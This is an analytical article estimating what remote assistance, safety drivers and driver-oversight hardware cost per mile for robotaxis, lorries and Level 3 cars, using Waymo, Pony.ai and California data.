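A company also pays staff for time when they are not answering requests. In letters to Senator Markey, Tesla described shifts with 7.5 hours at the desk and two 15-minute breaks, while May Mobility's staff work 6 hours 55 minutes of a shift that lasts 7 hours 45 minutes, excluding lunch. If the company pays for the short breaks, each hour on duty costs between 7 and 12 per cent more than the hourly wage. The table uses 12 per cent, plus an assumed 30 per cent for benefits and payroll taxes.

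| Staff | Cost per hour on duty | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at a flat $30 | $30 | 9 cents |
| Everyone at Uber's wage, plus breaks and benefits | $38 | 11 cents |
| Everyone at May Mobility's top salary, plus breaks and benefits | $49 | 14 cents |
| Half at Uber's wage plus extras, half abroad at an assumed $10 in total | $24 | 7 cents |

Waymo's true figure is probably near the bottom of this range, because about half of its agents work in the Philippines.

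Waymo's fleet has grown since February. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported 4,000 vehicles in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reported more than half a million paid rides a week. If the same 70 agents now supported 500,000 rides of the same average length, the cost would drop to 7 cents a mile. If Waymo has hired agents in proportion to rides, the cost is still 9 cents. At February's ratio of agents to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty, which would cost roughly $120 million a year.

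### Thirty-six minutes of labour for each stop

Waymo's reports to California's regulator give some idea of how often its cars need help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides.

If Waymo staffed California as it staffed its whole fleet in February, it paid for about 36 minutes of labour per stop, or $18 at the assumed wage. An agent presumably spends only a few of those minutes on the stop, and the rest handling requests that the regulator doesn't count as stops and waiting for the next request.

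The rate of stops per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo told Markey that better software had materially reduced requests per mile over time, and two quarters of data are too few to contradict that. But if the rate stays flat, the company will need more remote labour as its mileage grows, though the increase will be less than proportional because a larger pool of staff is more efficient.

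Empty cars also send requests for help. In the same quarter, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's California miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1 per cent. At that share, a cost of 9 cents per mile driven works out to 17 cents per mile with a rider.

These sums leave out several groups of staff. Uber's advertisement mentions separate workers for rider support and for help in the field. A driverless taxi service needs rider support in any case, since passengers lose their phones and get out at the wrong place. Field crews are harder to classify, because a service without remote help would need more of them.

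Managers add little to the cost per mile of a large fleet. Waymo's *Senior Remote Assistance & Vehicle Dispatch Strategy & Planning PgM* (2026), an advertisement for a planning manager, lists a salary of $190,000 to $234,000 a year. That comes to about a tenth of a cent a mile when spread over about 208 million miles.

Motional told Markey that its training programme takes about 60 days. If those are calendar days, a trainee earns roughly $10,000 before answering a request alone. If the worker then stays two years, training adds about $2.50 to the cost of each hour worked, or 0.7 cents a mile at Waymo's staffing level.

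### From one car per person to a hundred

A safety driver who costs $30 an hour adds $2 a mile in a car averaging 15 mph. Uber's wage, with the allowances for breaks and benefits, would raise that to $2.50. At 15 mph, Waymo's weekly mileage takes about 267,000 hours of driving, so its fleet would need nearly 1,600 safety drivers at work at any moment, compared with 70 remote agents.

Labour cost per mile depends as much on speed as on staffing. A car covers more miles in each paid hour on a motorway, so the same safety driver, at $30 an hour, costs 50 cents a mile at 60 mph (97 km/h). The table shows the labour cost at that rate for vehicles that are on the road.

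| Vehicles per operator | City, 15 mph | Motorway, 60 mph | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 50 cents | Safety driver |
| 3 | 67 cents | 17 cents | China's 2023 guidelines |
| 20 | 10 cents | 2.5 cents | Pony.ai, early 2025 |
| 30 | 7 cents | 1.7 cents | Pony.ai's target for the end of 2025 |
| 100 | 2 cents | 0.5 cents | None reported |

The figures for Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, come from a newsletter quoted by the website Human Progress. The newsletter says that China's requirement has since loosened and that Waymo is far ahead because each of its agents covers 43 vehicles. But the 43 includes parked cars. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph when in service, each agent covers only about 23 that are driving. If Pony.ai's ratio of 20 counts only cars on the road, the two companies' ratios are nearly equal.

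Most of the savings from assigning more cars to each operator come from the first few cars. Going from one city car per operator to three saves $1.33 a mile, and going from three to 20 saves another 57 cents. Going from 30 to 100 saves less than 5 cents, while each operator gets three times as many requests. A company that already has 30 cars per operator therefore has little to gain from raising the ratio, and it may lose more than it saves if its cars start blocking junctions.

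Keeping extra staff on duty for rare emergencies is expensive. In the earlier example of a power cut, 1,000 cars on the road needed 14 workers on a normal day and about 127 during the blackout. The usual 14 cost 2.8 cents a mile, and keeping the other 113 permanently on duty would add 23 cents a mile. Calling them in at double pay for six hours would cost about $41,000 per blackout, which a fleet of that size could afford, but they could not help until they reached their desks.

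### What published models leave out

Goodall's estimate of 19,072 remote workers for the whole United States implies a far lower premium. His paper on emergency lockdowns cites 101 billion hours of vehicle operation a year, which is about 2.8 trillion miles at the average speed he used in the staffing model. Paying the 19,072 workers $30 an hour would cost about 0.04 cents a mile, roughly 1/200 of the cost of Waymo's remote help.

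The main reason is the request rate. Goodall's figure amounts to one request every 11,000 miles, whereas the California records show a stop for assistance every 206 miles. His model also allows five minutes per request, while Waymo pays for 36 minutes of labour per stop. The model gives a fair estimate of what remote help might cost if cars seldom needed it, but a company preparing a budget today should start from the California rate.

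Remote driving costs much more than remote assistance because somebody has to steer for the whole trip. Goodall notes that with one remote driver per vehicle, a company saves money over having a driver on board only by hiring where wages are lower. Lorry fleets can save more by sharing drivers. In a Dutch simulation by Madadi and colleagues, the fleet needed at most 0.6 remote drivers per lorry to avoid delay, and the team considers 0.4 feasible if the company accepts short delays.

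A driver on board is paid for the whole delivery round, although the lorry is on the road for only half of it. At $30 an hour and an assumed 40 mph (64 km/h), the driver costs $1.50 for each mile driven. Remote driving costs 90 cents a mile with 0.6 drivers per lorry and 60 cents with 0.4. These figures cover only labour, so the company would have to subtract the cost of the desks, cameras and data link from its savings. Remote driving would still be several times as expensive as Waymo's remote assistance.

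### The price of the controls

Much of the equipment in an automated car would be there without a human.

| Part | Price per vehicle | Needed in a driverless car? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual steering controls | About $1,000 | No |
| Brake pedal, and systems for a driver's view through the windscreen | Not priced separately | No, under proposed US rules |
| Driver-monitoring camera | About $26 | No |
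| Backup steering and brakes | Outside the premium | Yes |
| Data link | Mainly extra video traffic | Yes |

NHTSA estimated in 2022 that leaving out manual steering controls would save $995 per vehicle built in 2050, with a likely range of $636 to $1,350, in 2018 dollars. These savings are net of the cost of giving whoever sits in the former driver's seat the same protection as the front passenger.

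In a robotaxi that drives 70,000 miles a year, the controls cost only 0.3 cents a mile over five years. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) assumes that mileage for a taxi, based on New York data, and Waymo's fleet averaged about the same rate in February. In a private car that covers 150,000 miles in its lifetime, the controls cost 0.7 cents a mile.

Some other parts are needed only by a human driver. In June 2026 NHTSA began work on a rule that would let vehicles without manual controls omit the brake pedal, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. A March proposal covers windscreen-clearing equipment, which NHTSA describes as an unnecessary cost in a vehicle that nobody drives by hand. Cars with manual controls would still have to meet the existing requirements.

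Monitoring the driver is cheap too. ABI Research forecast sales of 19 million monitoring units for $502 million in 2022, or about $26 each. The forecast is old, and it covers suppliers' revenue, so a carmaker's full cost, including installation and software, would be higher. In the European Union, monitoring is hardly an extra cost any more, because basic distraction monitoring became compulsory in new vehicles in July 2026, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*.

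Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* estimates that fitting driver-monitoring cameras to every car and light commercial vehicle in the Australian state of Victoria would save $2.82 in injury costs for each dollar spent. Most of that benefit would come from people driving by hand, so the estimate doesn't show how well the cameras work before a takeover.

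The cost of keeping a human available shouldn't include backup steering and brakes, because a driverless car needs them at least as much as a Level 3 car does. A Level 2 car can rely on its driver instead, which is one reason Level 2 systems are cheaper to build.

A robotaxi needs a data link even without remote staff, to receive bookings and report faults, but remote staff also need live video. Suppose each stop requires four minutes of video at 10 megabits a second, and mobile data costs $1 a gigabyte, a price invented for this example. Each stop then uses 0.3 gigabytes, and with one stop every 206 miles the video costs 0.15 cents a mile. A remote driver who needs the same video throughout a city trip would use 4.5 gigabytes an hour, which costs 30 cents a mile. This difference is another reason companies prefer remote assistance to remote driving.

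### What buyers paid for Level 3

BMW Group sold its Level 3 system in Germany for €6,000, including tax. S&P Global (2026) puts the price of such systems at €6,000 to €7,000. Mercedes customers in the United States had to order a car with the right hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it, according to InsideEVs.

These prices are a poor measure of what it costs to keep a human available. S&P Global says a Level 3 car requires lidar, radar, cameras, powerful computers and weather data, and a driverless car would need most of this too. The parts needed only because a person might take over make up a small fraction of the total cost.

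An owner who spends 50 hours a year in motorway traffic slow enough for BMW's system and keeps the car for six years would pay €20 for each hour in which she may look away from the road. A Mercedes driver with the same 50 hours would pay $50 an hour for the subscription alone. Owners who rarely meet such traffic pay far more per hour, and the system often switched itself off.

electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) gives both companies' reasoning as expensive technology that works in few situations. According to S&P Global, BMW's research chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough for a profit. A system that worked at 130 km/h for a whole journey might sell much better, since the same €6,000 would buy many more hours.

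### Costs that appear on no invoice

The owner of a Level 3 car has to stay awake in case it needs her to take over. If she would pay $30 to sleep through a six-hour overnight trip instead of watching films, staying available costs her $5 an hour, or about 8 cents a mile at 60 mph. A remote worker who covered 20 such cars would cost 2.5 cents a mile for each car. On a long night drive, remote help may well be cheaper than keeping the owner awake, provided the car can stop safely by itself and doesn't need anyone to react within seconds.

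A lorry driver's hours are a larger expense. US rules allow 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty, and time at the controls counts even if the automated driving system is steering. At 60 mph the lorry covers 660 miles before the driver has to rest. A driverless lorry that spent 20 hours a day on the road would cover 1,200 miles at the same speed.

Suppose the lorry itself costs $200 a day in lease payments and insurance. That comes to 30 cents a mile with a standby driver and 17 cents without one. The driver's wage adds 50 cents, so using a standby driver costs about 63 cents a mile more. Two drivers taking turns could keep the lorry moving for most of the day, but the company would have to pay both. This helps explain why Aurora keeps its remote staff in an office, where a new shift can take over while the lorries keep driving.

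Speed restrictions can also make trips longer. Mercedes' system eventually worked at up to 95 km/h. If a driver could use it for a whole 400-kilometre trip, it would take 68 minutes longer than at 130 km/h. At an assumed $15 an hour, the lost time costs 7 cents a mile. Only part of this counts towards the premium, because the limit partly reflects what the sensors can detect. But a lower speed also gives a distracted driver more time for each takeover, so designers have an extra reason to limit speed when the system depends on the driver.

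Restrictions on routes affect robotaxis more. A taxi that avoids motorways takes longer on some trips and can't offer others. Waymo paused freeway driving from May to late July 2026, which gives a rough idea of the loss. According to Hubbard, Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from a peak of 330,400 in April. Average trips also got longer between the second and third quarters, although he thinks a larger service area and airport rides may have contributed.

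### When a human is worth the money

Waymo's remote staff can be worth 9 cents a mile even if they prevent no crashes, because without them someone would have to drive out to each car that could not resolve its own problem. If a visit costs $50, remote help at $18 per stop breaks even when 36 per cent of stops would otherwise need one. The true share is unknown and could be lower, since many cars move off by themselves. However, this calculation leaves out the passengers' lost time and the traffic held up behind a stationary car. Remote help also arrives within seconds, whereas a van may take half an hour.

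The case for remote staff as protection against collisions is much weaker. Waymo told Markey that its cars' requests for remote help are not meant to prevent collisions in real time. Its cars had 201 collisions in California between July and September, or 6 per million miles, counting every contact, however minor. Remote help costs about $88,000 per million miles, and almost all of that has to be justified by getting cars moving again and dealing with the aftermath of crashes.

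A safety driver costs $2 a mile. If society values preventing a death at $13 million, then counting deaths alone, the driver must prevent at least one death every 6.5 million miles to be worth the cost. US traffic kills about one person every 71 million miles, based on the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in Waymo's letter and Goodall's mileage figure. Even if the safety driver prevented every death, the automated driving system on its own would have to be about 11 times as deadly as average US traffic to justify the cost.

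Including injuries and damage would lower that threshold, perhaps considerably. On a motorway, where a safety driver costs 50 cents a mile, the system would need to be less than three times as deadly as average to justify going without one. A company testing new software can't be sure that it is that safe, so paying someone to watch is reasonable, even though the Tempe crash shows that a safety driver may not be watching. The expense is harder to justify for a mature system. Waymo reports that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas.

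Suspensions can cost more than remote staff do. Waymo lost about 42,000 rides a week in California between April's peak and the summer. At an assumed $20 a ride, that is about $850,000 a week, more than twice the February wage bill for remote assistance worldwide. The comparison is rough because summer demand may have been weak anyway, and a car that carries fewer passengers costs less to run.

Staff who checked reports of roadworks and marked closed lanes on the cars' maps might have prevented the suspension, though more agents waiting for requests probably would not have. Keeping ten of these staff on duty around the clock would cost about $2.6 million a year, or 1.3 cents a mile for the February fleet. They would pay for themselves by sparing the company three weeks of such losses a year, but they could do that only if closures were reported before the cars arrived.
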